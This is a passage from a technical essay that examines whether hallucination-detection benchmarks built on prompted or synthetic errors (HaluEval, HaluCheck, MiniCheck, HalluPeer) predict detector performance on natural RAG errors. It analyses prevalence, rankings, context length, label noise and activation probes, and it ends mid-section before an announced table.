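Prevalence also depends on which model writes the answers. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 4.4% of GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth are hallucinated and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. If the judge caught hallucinations and raised false alarms at its average RAGTruth rates for both models, 16% of its flags on GPT-4's answers would be correct, compared with 81% on Llama's. It may do worse on GPT-4's errors if they are subtler. A company that switches its assistant to a model that hallucinates less should therefore expect a larger share of the detector's flags to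 be false alarms, even if the detector works as well as before.

### Whether the ranking of detectors holds

A benchmark with misleading scores could still help a team choose between detectors if it ranked them correctly. Chen and colleagues tested six detectors in all, and for five of them they also give results on Dolly (NC), a small set of natural errors from seven models. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ | Dolly (NC) |
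|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 | 0.733 |
| Judge, optimized prompt | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.743 | 0.646 |
| Judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.692 |
| Judge, three examples | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.660 |

Without the fine-tuned model, the detectors' order on RAGTruth is the exact reverse of their order on HaluEval, a rank correlation of −1. This is not strong evidence against HaluEval, because the order also varies widely among the sets of natural errors. HaluEval's correlation is −0.3 with TRIVIA+ and 0.6 with Dolly, so its average across the three natural sets is about −0.2. Between natural sets, the correlation is −0.6 for RAGTruth and Dolly and 0.3 and 0.4 for the other two pairs, an average of about 0.

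These correlations are very rough because the five detectors are minor variations of two methods. They depend mostly on whether SelfCheckGPT beats the judge. It does on HaluEval and Dolly, it loses badly on RAGTruth, and on TRIVIA+ the result depends on which model writes the extra answers. AUROC also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because a yes or no can't rank answers that get the same verdict. So HaluEval did not predict the RAGTruth ranking of these five detectors, but neither did Dolly, even though its errors are natural.

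The judge's relative steadiness is consistent with a broader comparison. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on four datasets with output from 37 language models. The metrics often disagreed with human judgments, and LLM judges, particularly GPT-4, performed best overall. The comparison doesn't isolate prompted errors, so it is stronger evidence for using LLM judges than for any view of HaluEval.

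### Context length

The benchmarks also differ in how much text a detector has to check an answer against. The median context has 321 characters in HaluEval, about 1,200 in RAGTruth and 2,800 in TRIVIA+. Some TRIVIA+ contexts are far longer, which raises the mean to 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Chen and colleagues divided the TRIVIA+ results by context length and found that F1 fell sharply above 5,000 characters:

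| Detector | Under 1,000 | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |

Any errors in these answers are natural, so the origin of the errors can't explain the decline. Differences in prevalence might explain some of it, but the published breakdown doesn't give the share of hallucinated answers in each group. If the judge's overall rates also applied to long contexts, it would score 0.621 there at a prevalence of 26%, compared with 35% across TRIVIA+. At 26%, the fine-tuned model should score about 0.59 and SelfCheckGPT with Claude about 0.61. They scored 0.50 and 0.51, so long contexts probably made detection harder for them.

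The fine-tuned model was also at a disadvantage on long contexts because Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of TRIVIA+'s training examples out of its training.

Length explains much less of the gap between HaluEval and the natural sets. The longest RAGTruth contexts have about 2,800 characters, which is below the range where scores on TRIVIA+ fell sharply. On TRIVIA+ contexts of under 1,000 characters, which are closer to HaluEval's in length, the fine-tuned model still scored only 0.725. If its error rates were the same as on HaluEval, prevalence alone could lower the score that far only if fewer than one in 200 examples contained hallucinations.

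The amount of training data is harder to rule out. HaluEval's question-answering part has more than three times as many labeled answers as RAGTruth's and about six times as many as TRIVIA+. TRIVIA+ also draws on five different source datasets, from web searches to articles on COVID-19, so the fine-tuned model had fewer examples of each kind. A fair test would train it on the same number of answers from each benchmark. It might still do much better on HaluEval, because a simple length cutoff does well there, but the size of the difference could change.

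### Label quality

Chen and colleagues also measured how much scores depend on the labels alone. They kept the TRIVIA+ answers and the detectors' verdicts but replaced the human labels with an LLM judge's verdicts. This seems to be the ordinary judge in the test, because it has the same prompt and the same accuracy, 74.9%. The F1 of the judge with three examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, presumably because the new labels came from a nearly identical judge that tended to make the same mistakes. It fell to 0.613 when they instead flipped 15% of the human labels at random. The rise is an extreme case, since neither HaluEval nor RAGTruth takes its labels from the judge under test. The fall of 0.08 is a better guide to how much labeling errors could change scores on those benchmarks, and it is less than half of the 0.21 drop in the ordinary judge's F1 from HaluEval to RAGTruth.

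RAGTruth's labels could make detectors look worse than they are. In the recheck described earlier, researchers found 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses in RAGTruth as the first annotators had. If the same were true of the test answers here, 31% would be hallucinated instead of 18%, and about 15% of the answers labeled correct would contain an error. If the judge flagged those answers as often as it flagged the other hallucinations, its real false positive rate would be about 9%, not 21%. These figures are only illustrative, because the recheck also covered other tasks and errors that people missed may also be hard for a judge to detect. Still, the judge could be better at detecting natural errors than HaluEval's, and the published scores can't confirm or rule this out.

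### Detectors that read a model's internal states

The detectors described so far use only text. A probe is instead trained to predict hallucinations from a language model's activations as the model processes an answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a probe called DRIFT and tested it with Llama-3.3-70B. At four depths in the upper part of the network, DRIFT averages the activations over the whole answer. It then records how this average changes between each pair of depths. A logistic regression uses the resulting 49,164 numbers to predict whether the answer is hallucinated.

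DRIFT's AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's stored answers but fell to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran the test with answers that a model had generated freely. On RAGTruth it was 0.47, no better than guessing. They attribute most of the HaluEval score to how the benchmark is built, partly because their text-similarity baseline also scored highly there.

The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is the most relevant of these results because it comes closest to changing only the origin of the answers. The benchmark stays the same, so context length can't explain the fall, and AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. Labeling errors could still contribute. HaluEval's stored answers come with labels, but someone has to check new ones, and unreliable checking would lower the AUROC of even a perfect detector. A stronger experiment would have people label the new answers and would run several kinds of detector on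 both sets. It could use answers from the models in *CHORD*, which were told to answer strictly from HaluEval's passages.

The RAGTruth result is much weaker evidence. In a separate table, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report how probes trained on one benchmark do on another. A probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.507 on RAGTruth, and a probe trained on RAGTruth itself did no better, at 0.437. Because the method failed on RAGTruth whatever it was trained on, the HaluEval probe's low score is little evidence about whether training on prompted errors helps detect natural ones.

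The test was also small. It used 500 RAGTruth answers and set aside about 100 of them, with 31 hallucinations, for testing. With so few, a detector that guesses would often score between 0.38 and 0.62, and a modestly accurate one could easily look no better than guessing. The probe also had to learn how to use 49,164 numbers from only 400 examples.

Other parts of the paper contradict each other:

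- The text says that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. The 0.78 belongs to a method that measures how much activations vary across ten repeated answers. If it is correct, natural errors do leave a detectable trace inside the model, and the paper's main conclusion about RAGTruth is wrong.
- DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in a table meant to verify the high scores and 0.64 in the table of transfer results.
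- Hussain and Kantarcioglu class HaluBench as freely generated and treat DRIFT's 0.91 there as proof that it can detect real hallucinations. Most of HaluBench's hallucinations are prompted, as described earlier, and two-thirds of its items come from HaluEval itself.

Once HaluBench is classified correctly, DRIFT does well on two benchmarks made up mainly of prompted errors and fails on the one with natural errors. The probe trained on HaluEval also scored 0.725 on HaluBench, which is easier to explain if the two contain similar or even identical items. These results fit the view that prompted errors are easier for probes. MedHallu doesn't fit, because its errors are also prompted but DRIFT scored 0.55 on it in the main table and 0.89 in the verification table.

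Chen and colleagues also measured an AUROC of 0.908 for SelfCheckGPT on HaluEval, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 0.43. One team may have compared the stored answer with new answers, while the other compared the new answers only with each other. The stored answer would then not affect the other team's score, which would have to be close to chance. Whatever the reason, the scores from these two implementations differ more on the same benchmark than most detectors' scores differ between benchmarks.

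In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested several probes and related methods on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, one of the models that wrote its responses. On question answering, the AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, so these detectors were weak but mostly better than guessing. Some of the higher scores depend on choosing the best layer for the task. A logistic regression scored 0.69 with that layer, but 0.57 with the layer that worked best across all of RAGTruth. Together with the fine-tuned text detector's 0.871, these results make it very likely that RAGTruth's errors are detectable.

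A detector can score above chance on RAGTruth just by recognizing which task a response came from. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business overviews but in only about half of its other responses, so a program that labels every business overview hallucinated and everything else correct has an AUROC of 0.712 on the three tasks combined. ReDeEP, a more complex detector that compares how much a model draws on its context and on its memory, got 0.733. Its AUROC was 0.636 on question answering alone and 0.395 on business overviews, which is worse than random guessing.

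A probe can easily learn this shortcut because the business records are in JSON format, and a simple classifier could identify that task perfectly from the model's activations. A benchmark of natural errors can therefore still contain surface cues. Dubanowska and colleagues point out that RAGTruth reported results for each task separately, which avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues used only the question-answering part, so their scores are also unaffected.

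Probes trained on RAGTruth did not transfer well either. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, the question-answering probes scored between 0.49 and 0.51. When Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP's settings on RAGTruth and tested it on a version of Dolly, its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.62 when they tuned it on Dolly. Both datasets contain natural errors. A probe trained on HaluEval may well fail on a company's assistant, but one trained on another system's natural errors may fail too.

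### When prompted errors are the hard ones

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports almost perfect detection of synthetic errors and complete failure on "real" ones, nearly the opposite of the pattern Chen and colleagues report. However, the "real" errors come from HaluEval.

The study combines three cheap measures of how well an answer fits its context. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to estimate whether the context implies the answer, and the third counts shared words. The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. Sinha took about 600 answers known to be hallucinated, scored them and set the threshold so that the detector would flag 95% of them. The method guarantees roughly the same rate on new hallucinations, provided that they come from the same distribution.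 It guarantees nothing about false alarms, so the experiment measured those:

| Test set | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

For the Natural Questions test, Sinha made false answers by pairing each question with an answer from a different document. These answers are about the wrong subject and share little with the passage, so all three measures can detect them. HaluEval's false answers are on the right subject and often close to the truth. For example, a program that compares general meaning rates "U.S. Highway 70" as very similar to "U.S. Highway 60".

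Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write HaluEval's false answers and make them sound plausible, so these answers can't show what ChatGPT's unintended mistakes look like. Sinha classes HaluEval as real because ChatGPT produced the answers, and argues that training models to please people has made their mistakes more convincing. But Sinha's study compares two kinds of artificial error, one much cruder than the other.

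The 100% false-alarm rate is also less bad than it sounds, because it results from requiring the detector to catch 95% of hallucinations. The NLI model had an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval. It scored how fully the context supported each answer from 0 to 1, and correct answers averaged 0.93 while hallucinated ones averaged 0.42. Many hallucinated answers scored close to 0 and were easy to catch, but some scored almost 1, so catching 95% of them meant flagging every answer below about 0.999, including nearly all of the correct ones. A team that needed to catch only half of the hallucinations could have used a much lower threshold and had far fewer false alarms.

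GPT-4o mini, used as a judge on 200 of the HaluEval answers, flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha lists this beside the 100% as if both were measured at 95% detection, but the judge answers only yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. With equal numbers of true and false answers, its published F1 of 0.91 implies that it caught about 89% of the hallucinations, while its AUROC of 0.94 implies 95%. The judge was clearly far better than the measures that use less compute, but it may not have reached 95% detection.

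This judge's false positive rate of 7% is also much lower than the 24% of the Claude judge that Chen and colleagues used on HaluEval. The 7% comes from only about 100 correct answers, so the true rate could be as high as 14%. Even so, the gap between the two judges seems larger than the gap between the Claude judge's results on HaluEval and RAGTruth. The prompts may explain the difference between the judges, since Chen and colleagues told theirs to confirm that the article supports every part of the answer, whereas Sinha asked only whether the response was faithful.

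Another version of Sinha's paper adds results for natural errors. At the same 95% target, the low-compute measures flagged 88% of the correct answers in RAGTruth and 50% in WikiBio, a set of short biographies by GPT-3. The RAGTruth figure is based on only 65 correct answers and has a confidence interval of 77% to 95%. For these measures, HaluEval's prompted errors were therefore at least as hard to separate from correct answers as natural ones. A team that tested them only on HaluEval would have rejected them, as it would have on RAGTruth.

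## When synthetic errors are a usable substitute

Only about one in 58 of the authentic peer reviews in *HalluPeer* contained an error. If a company's assistant made errors at that rate, people would have to check about 29,000 answers to collect 500 natural errors. A language model can write 500 labeled false answers at little expense.

Qiu and colleagues used synthetic errors in HaluCheck, their benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts, partly because of cost. Natural errors also vary between models, so a collection of older models' mistakes, such as RAGTruth, may be a poor guide to a new model's.

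Because its builders know which words they changed, HaluCheck can test both whether a detector rejects a text and whether it finds the wrong words. GPT-5.4 scored 71% for judging the English texts but had an F1 of 0.43 for locating the altered words. With natural errors, annotators have to mark every wrong phrase by hand, as they did for RAGTruth.

Synthetic errors can also be replaced. Once a test is public, new models may be trained on its answers and can then score well by memorizing them. The builders can rerun their process on new passages to make a new test. This protects against memorized answers, but if the same models write the new test, it will have the same patterns of wording as the old one.

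How realistic synthetic errors must be depends on their use. A test for one specific weakness can use errors that are rare in practice. Training data can look quite artificial if training on it helps a detector catch natural errors. Estimating how a detector will perform in use is much more demanding, because both the errors and the correct answers must be realistic.

### Testing one weakness at a time

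Suppose the company wants to know whether its detector detects wrong numbers. It can take 200 correct answers from its own assistant, change one number in each and run the detector on both versions. Only the number has changed, so a detector that passes both versions has missed the error. Natural errors rarely allow this comparison, because an answer with a wrong number usually also involves a different question and document from the correct answers. The test works equally well whether wrong numbers make up 2% or 40% of the assistant's real errors.

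Qiu and colleagues did something similar with agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as search engines. They took records of real agent runs, altered one step in each and adjusted the later steps to match. In one record, a database returned an author's ID as 5 and the altered step gave it as 8. Across 14 language models acting as judges, average recall was 84% for misread results like this one and 82% for faulty tool calls, but only 73% for planning errors, in which the agent acts on a premise that nothing in the record supports.

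In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a detector for Sinhala-to-English translation on five kinds of inserted error. Its F1 for locating the altered words was 0.93 when a word had been replaced with its opposite, but 0.80 when the subject and object had been swapped, as in "the client contacted the manager" for "the manager contacted the client". Every word in a swapped sentence still has a counterpart in the source, so the detector has to work out who did what.

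But benchmark builders may misjudge which errors are hard to detect. HaluCheck sorts its altered texts into obvious, moderate and subtle cases. On average, the judges caught 88% of the obvious cases, 77% of the moderate ones and 82% of the subtle ones. The subtle cases had higher recall than the moderate ones, possibly because the subtle texts contain more errors. One printed example of a subtle case has six changes, while the moderate example has four.

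The labels also have to be right. Qiu and colleagues checked 100 cases from each part of HaluCheck by hand and found that about 98% of the changes to the English texts were valid, compared with 84% of the changes to the Chinese agent records. If a judge misses an error in the Chinese records, there is a fair chance that the inserted error was invalid.

### Training a detector

The strongest evidence for training on synthetic errors comes from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). Tang and colleagues changed the evidence while keeping the claim fixed, whereas HaluEval changes the answer and leaves the passage as it is.

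One method starts with a claim, such as that a product's warranty lasts 24 months and covers water damage. It splits the claim into two facts and has GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that imply it only when combined. For the first fact, these might be "The X5 comes with the standard warranty" and "The standard warranty lasts 24 months." GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all four sentences and supports the claim, and another that leaves one out and usually doesn't support it. A second method starts with real documents, has GPT-4 summarize parts of them, and removes sentences from the documents one at a time.

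The same claim can therefore appear once as supported and once as unsupported, so a detector can't infer the label from the claim's length or style. It can't reliably use document length either, because a shortened document still supports any claim that doesn't depend on the missing sentence.

Tang and colleagues tested their detectors on ten datasets of human-labeled claims. Models had written nearly all of the claims, and nobody had inserted errors. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so the score doesn't depend on how common unsupported claims are.

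| Detector | Training examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 163,000 from ANLI, an existing inference dataset | 61.4% |
| Flan-T5-large (MiniCheck) | 14,000 synthetic and 21,000 from ANLI | 74.7% |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million | 70.4% |
| AlignScore, trained further (MiniCheck) | 14,000 synthetic in addition | 72.7% |
| GPT-4, prompted | None for this task | 75.3% |

The first two rows suggest a gain of 13 points, but the two detectors also learned from different selections of ANLI examples. The AlignScore rows give a fairer comparison because the synthetic examples were the main addition. Adding 14,000 of them to a model already trained on 4.7 million examples raised the score by 2.3 points, a modest gain but a notable one for so few examples. Tang and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead of tuning one on each dataset, so the results don't depend on labeled examples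 that a new user wouldn't have.

GPT-4 is now old, and newer small models start from a much higher level. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B entirely on synthetic claims. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote web pages in 18 styles, then wrote one claim about each, half supported and half not. Because the same model wrote both kinds, the detector couldn't learn to tell them apart by author, as a detector could in HaluEval.

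On an expanded version of the same test, which includes RAGTruth, the training raised average balanced accuracy from 73.8% to 75.7%. Almost all of this gain came from two of the 11 datasets. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on WiCE, which consists of claims that people wrote for Wikipedia, and by 8.8 points on the other. It fell on five of the remaining nine datasets.

On RAGTruth, the most relevant part for RAG, the score rose from 83.7% to 84.0%. RAGTruth has 1,266 hallucinated claims in this test, so a 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. By comparison, turning off the trained model's step-by-step reasoning lowered its RAGTruth score by 21.8 points. Bergeron and colleagues showed that a model trained only on synthetic errors can perform well on natural ones, but the untrained model was already nearly as good.

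Training on synthetic errors can also make a detector worse at finding other errors. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck examples, and both improved on new HaluCheck cases. On other benchmarks, they got better at Chinese text but worse at English text and agent records. The English result is weak evidence about natural errors, because a language model wrote that test's false answers too. The agent records came from AgentHallu, a collection of natural errors, so the drop there is clearer evidence that the training didn't transfer.

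### Earlier results from summarization and translation

Summarization researchers had run into similar trouble before ChatGPT existed. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared the mistakes of real summarization models with two kinds of synthetic error. The simpler kind came mainly from swapping names, numbers or pronouns in a correct summary, or negating a sentence. The other kind came from using a paraphrasing model's tenth-best version of a summary, which they assumed would contain more mistakes than the best one.

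Neither kind of synthetic error matched the real errors well. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 60% of the errors were cases where a leading model of the time added something that wasn't in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there. Swapping names or numbers is unlikely to produce a mistake like this. Detectors trained on the synthetic errors did poorly on real ones.

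Goyal and Durrett also found that detectors trained on human-labeled XSum errors did not transfer to CNN/Daily Mail, where the models made different mistakes. The study's summarization models are long out of date, so its percentages don't describe current summaries.

In machine translation, a hallucination is usually a fluent translation that has little to do with the source sentence. Researchers often provoked hallucinations by tampering with the input. According to *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) had traced these to unusual training examples that the model had memorized, and natural hallucinations to noise in the training data. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, they reproduced two common types of natural hallucination with particular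 patterns of noise. Recreating the cause of an error may therefore produce more realistic errors than editing a correct output to look wrong.

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) criticized earlier studies for relying on artificial settings that make hallucination more common than it normally is. They instead annotated more than 3,400 translations that a model had produced from ordinary inputs.

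The study by Obeysekara and Jayatilleke shows that this criticism still applies in 2026. They built 45,000 examples because no labeled errors existed for Sinhala-to-English translation, and their detector had an AUROC of 0.970 on new synthetic errors. To check that it used the Sinhala source, they replaced each source sentence with an unrelated one. The detector went from flagging 4.5% of correct translations to flagging all of them, which shows that it uses the source.

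But a second version of the detector, trained and tested without the source, still reached an AUROC of 0.850. The inserted errors therefore leave strong cues in the English, such as odd word choices. The first experiment can't rule out that the full detector uses these cues as well as the source.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system, but nobody labeled them, so the number of correct flags is unknown. Some were probably false alarms over synonyms, because the training labels often treated harmless rewordings, such as "stated" for "said", as hallucinations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke acknowledge that thresholds set on their balanced synthetic data flag too many real translations.

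### Why some synthetic data transfers and some does not

The more successful training sets, those of *MiniCheck* and *HalluGuard*, keep the writing style separate from the label, which HaluEval does not.

A detector could use shortcuts other than style, so it should also need the source to get the answer right. The simplest check is to train a second detector without the source, as Obeysekara and Jayatilleke did. If the second detector scores close to 0.5, the full detector's score must come mainly from comparing the text with the source. Qiu and colleagues used a weaker check. They found that HaluCheck's altered and original texts were, on average, similarly predictable to a language model, which doesn't rule out other cues that a trained classifier could use.

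Variety matters because a detector trained on swapped names may learn only to look for swapped names. *HalluPeer* addresses this with a hierarchy of 265 error concepts, which distinguishes, for example, misquoting a number from misdescribing an algorithm. *MiniCheck* avoids the problem by removing evidence instead of writing errors, so Tang and colleagues didn't have to guess which mistakes models make.

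*HalluPeer* also tested whether its detector had merely learned patterns specific to Qwen3-32B, the model that inserted the errors in its training data. When Mistral or Llama inserted the errors instead, detection F1 changed by at most about two percentage points. This rules out dependence on Qwen-specific patterns, but a detector that recognized machine-edited sentences in general would also pass the test, because all three models followed the same instructions to edit human sentences.

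These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in their tasks, models and amounts of data. None of the studies changed only one of these and measured the effect on natural errors, so it's unclear which matters most. A team can check whether synthetic errors work for its own detector by testing it on even a small number of natural errors.

### Estimating performance in use

The *HalluPeer* results show how far an estimate from synthetic errors can be off. The detectors were trained on altered reviews from the ICLR 2024 conference. The table compares their results on altered reviews from another conference, NeurIPS 2024, with those on the 1,161 authentic NeurIPS reviews. It also includes models that received only a prompt.

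| Detector | Altered reviews: caught / false alarms | Authentic reviews: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 85% / 13% | 20 of 20 / 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87% / 11% | 16 of 20 / 23% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 61% / 35% | 19 of 20 / 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 92% / 80% | 20 of 20 / 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | – | 17 of 20 / 0.3% |

*HalluPeer* doesn't list false alarm rates for its test with altered reviews, but they can be calculated from the published figures if half of the test reviews were altered. Accuracy is then the average of recall and the share of sound reviews that the detector passes. The trained Qwen3-32B had 86% accuracy and 85% recall, so it would have passed 87% of the sound reviews and wrongly flagged 13%.

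The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 13% of sound reviews in the synthetic test but 22% in the authentic set. One likely reason is that the builders of the synthetic test kept only sound reviews that a language model judged consistent with the meta-review, the summary that accompanies the final decision. The authentic set had no such filter. Some false alarms also arose because a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper. Making the synthetic errors realistic would not by itself have fixed either problem.

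The perfect recall is encouraging but rests on only 20 errors. A detector that catches 83% of errors in the long run would have about a 2% chance of catching all 20. The prompted Qwen3-32B had already caught 19, so training added one more. The drop in false alarms, from 337 to 252, is much better evidence that the synthetic training helped.

Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the errors with only three false alarms and no special training. The trained Qwen3-32B caught 20 but raised 252 false alarms. Chance could easily explain the difference in errors caught, but not the difference in false alarms. A team that could afford to run Opus on every review would probably choose it. *HalluPeer* suggests using Qwen3-32B to narrow 1,161 reviews to 272, which a person or a stronger model would then check.

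Some natural errors closely resemble inserted ones. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another wrote that a method minimizes a quantity that it actually maximizes. Both errors come from a separate check of 200 passages that the detector flagged in a larger set of reviews. Only 11 of those passages contained genuine errors. So the inserted errors can be realistic even though most of the detector's flags are wrong.

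### Whether synthetic tests preserve rankings

In the *HalluPeer* table, the ranking of the detectors on altered reviews only partly matches their ranking on authentic ones. Training improved Qwen3-32B on both kinds of review. But the trained 7B model did far better than the prompted 32B model on the altered reviews, while on the authentic ones it caught 16 errors to the prompted model's 19 and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. The synthetic test probably favored the trained detectors because they had learned from errors made in the same way.

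GPT-OSS-120B's false alarm rate fell from 80% to 33%, a suspiciously large change. The two tests may have used different prompts or given the model different parts of the paper. If so, the results for the prompted models aren't fully comparable between the columns.

Qiu and colleagues tested rankings more directly by scoring 14 language models on HaluCheck and on sets of natural errors, then correlating the scores. For accuracy on English text, the correlation was 0.95 and the rank correlation was 0.93. These high correlations suggest that HaluCheck can be used to identify which models are better at judging factual text.

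This part of HaluCheck differs a lot from RAG, though, because the judge sees a passage without any source and must rely on its own knowledge to decide whether the facts are true. Models with more knowledge will do better on both natural and synthetic errors, and the models tested ranged from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, with accuracies from 54% to 85%. A high correlation across such a wide range doesn't show that the test can distinguish between two similar models.

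Judging agent records is closer to RAG, because the judge must compare the agent's statements with material it is given. On this task, the correlation for accuracy was 0.17 and the rank correlation was 0.44. With 14 models, neither is clearly different from zero. Thirteen of the models had accuracies between 65% and 73%, so small chance differences could easily have changed their order.

Prevalence may also have contributed. Half of HaluCheck's agent records contain an error, compared with 64% of the natural ones. Suppose judge A catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags half of the correct records, while judge B catches 70% and wrongly flags 26%. On balanced data, B is more accurate, with 72% to A's 70%. At 64% prevalence, the same judges score about 71% and 76%, so A is more accurate. Recall doesn't depend on prevalence, and its correlation was 0.87, but that is less impressive than it sounds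 because a judge that flags nearly everything will have high recall on both sets.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that HaluCheck is a useful proxy for natural errors. The evidence supports this conclusion for factual text. For the agent records, it supports using HaluCheck to predict how many errors a judge will catch, but not to predict which judge will be most accurate overall.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied a related problem. They ranked complete RAG systems instead of detectors, and their synthetic material was questions with correct answers instead of hallucinations. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four document collections, two of which belonged to a software company. The researchers then checked whether these questions ranked the systems in the same order as questions from people.

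They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four systems form six pairs, so if the tests order one pair differently, $\tau$ is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

When the systems differed only in how they retrieved documents, the rankings mostly agreed. The average $\tau$ was 0.84 with BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and 0.67 with a measure of similar meaning. This was a fairly easy test, because systems that retrieved more text usually did better on both kinds of question. When the systems used different language models to write the answers, agreement was often low, and $\tau$ was sometimes negative.

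The synthetic questions were also easier. One asked which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a named film festival in 2009, which gives a search engine several specific terms to match. People's questions were often vaguer. The best passage for a synthetic question was usually at the top of the search results and was enough to answer it, while human questions often needed more than one passage. A company that tested its search on synthetic questions could therefore underestimate how much text it needs to retrieve to answer its staff's questions.

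van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the rankings of language models disagreed partly because GPT-4o, which wrote the synthetic questions and answers, was also one of the models being ranked. Its own style may have given it an advantage. But each human test had only about 100 questions, so two sets of human questions might also have ranked similar models differently.

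## How to build and check a more realistic benchmark

Most of a model's answers are correct and labeling them is slow, so researchers who collect natural errors usually filter the questions or answers first. The errors are still natural, but the filter affects which ones the benchmark includes and how common they are in it.

### TRIVIA+: filtered questions and many annotators

For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues took questions and passages from five existing datasets: TriviaQA and Natural Questions (general knowledge), MS MARCO (web searches), CovidQA (articles on COVID-19), and DROP (questions that require reasoning over a paragraph). They first had a large commercial model answer the questions. They can't name the model for legal reasons, but say that it dates from 2024 and has more than 150 billion parameters. They compared its answers with the reference answers using ROUGE, a measure of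 shared wording, and kept the questions whose answers scored below 0.1. Two smaller open models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

The filter is based on the assumption that an answer with few words in common with the reference is more likely to be wrong. Low overlap is a weak sign of error, because a correct answer can use different words. Even after filtering, about 82% of the commercial model's answers were faithful to the passage. The filter may also remove subtle errors, such as one wrong digit in an otherwise correct sentence. To check for this bias, Chen and colleagues compared detectors on answers with ROUGE scores below 0.01 and answers with scores from 0.01 to 0.1. The AUROCs differed by at most about 0.05 between the two groups. But both groups are below the cutoff, so the check doesn't cover the errors that the filter removed.

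The overall hallucination rate of 35% depends heavily on the mix of questions and models. It was 50% on DROP but 14% on CovidQA, and 43% for Mixtral but 18% for the commercial model. Gemma and Mixtral produced about five-sixths of the hallucinated answers, so TRIVIA+, like RAGTruth, mostly tests detectors on the errors of weaker models. The rate also falls from 40% for contexts under 1,000 characters to 28% for those over 5,000. This decline alone would lower the judge's F1 by about 0.09, which matches the drop reported earlier. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell by more than twice as much.

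Annotators from a pool of 18 labeled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (not relevant to the question). For the first third of the data, two people labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labeled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. For the rest, Chen and colleagues removed several of the least accurate annotators and had three people label each answer.

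The accuracy rates mentioned earlier, 77% for individual annotators and 89% when two agreed, suggest that annotators shared some mistakes. If there were only two labels and mistakes were independent, agreeing pairs would be right $0.77^2/(0.77^2+0.23^2)$, or 92%, of the time. With four labels, the figure should be even higher, because two annotators who are both wrong would often choose different labels. Adding more annotators therefore helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

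Each answer gets the strictest label given to any of its sentences. One answer about the Battle of Gettysburg correctly gives the dates and place, but adds that there were "over 50,000 casualties". The passage doesn't give a number, so the whole answer counts as hallucinated. Under this rule, annotators' mistakes are more likely to change the label of a long answer. If they wrongly reject 5% of sound sentences, a sound answer of five sentences has a 23% chance of being labeled hallucinated. Length could then predict the labels even if long answers contained no more real errors than short ones.

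### What happens when a judge supplies the labels

A language model can label answers much more cheaply than 18 people can, but the relabeling test described earlier shows how this can distort a comparison of detectors. The table gives the F1 scores of four detectors on the same TRIVIA+ answers:

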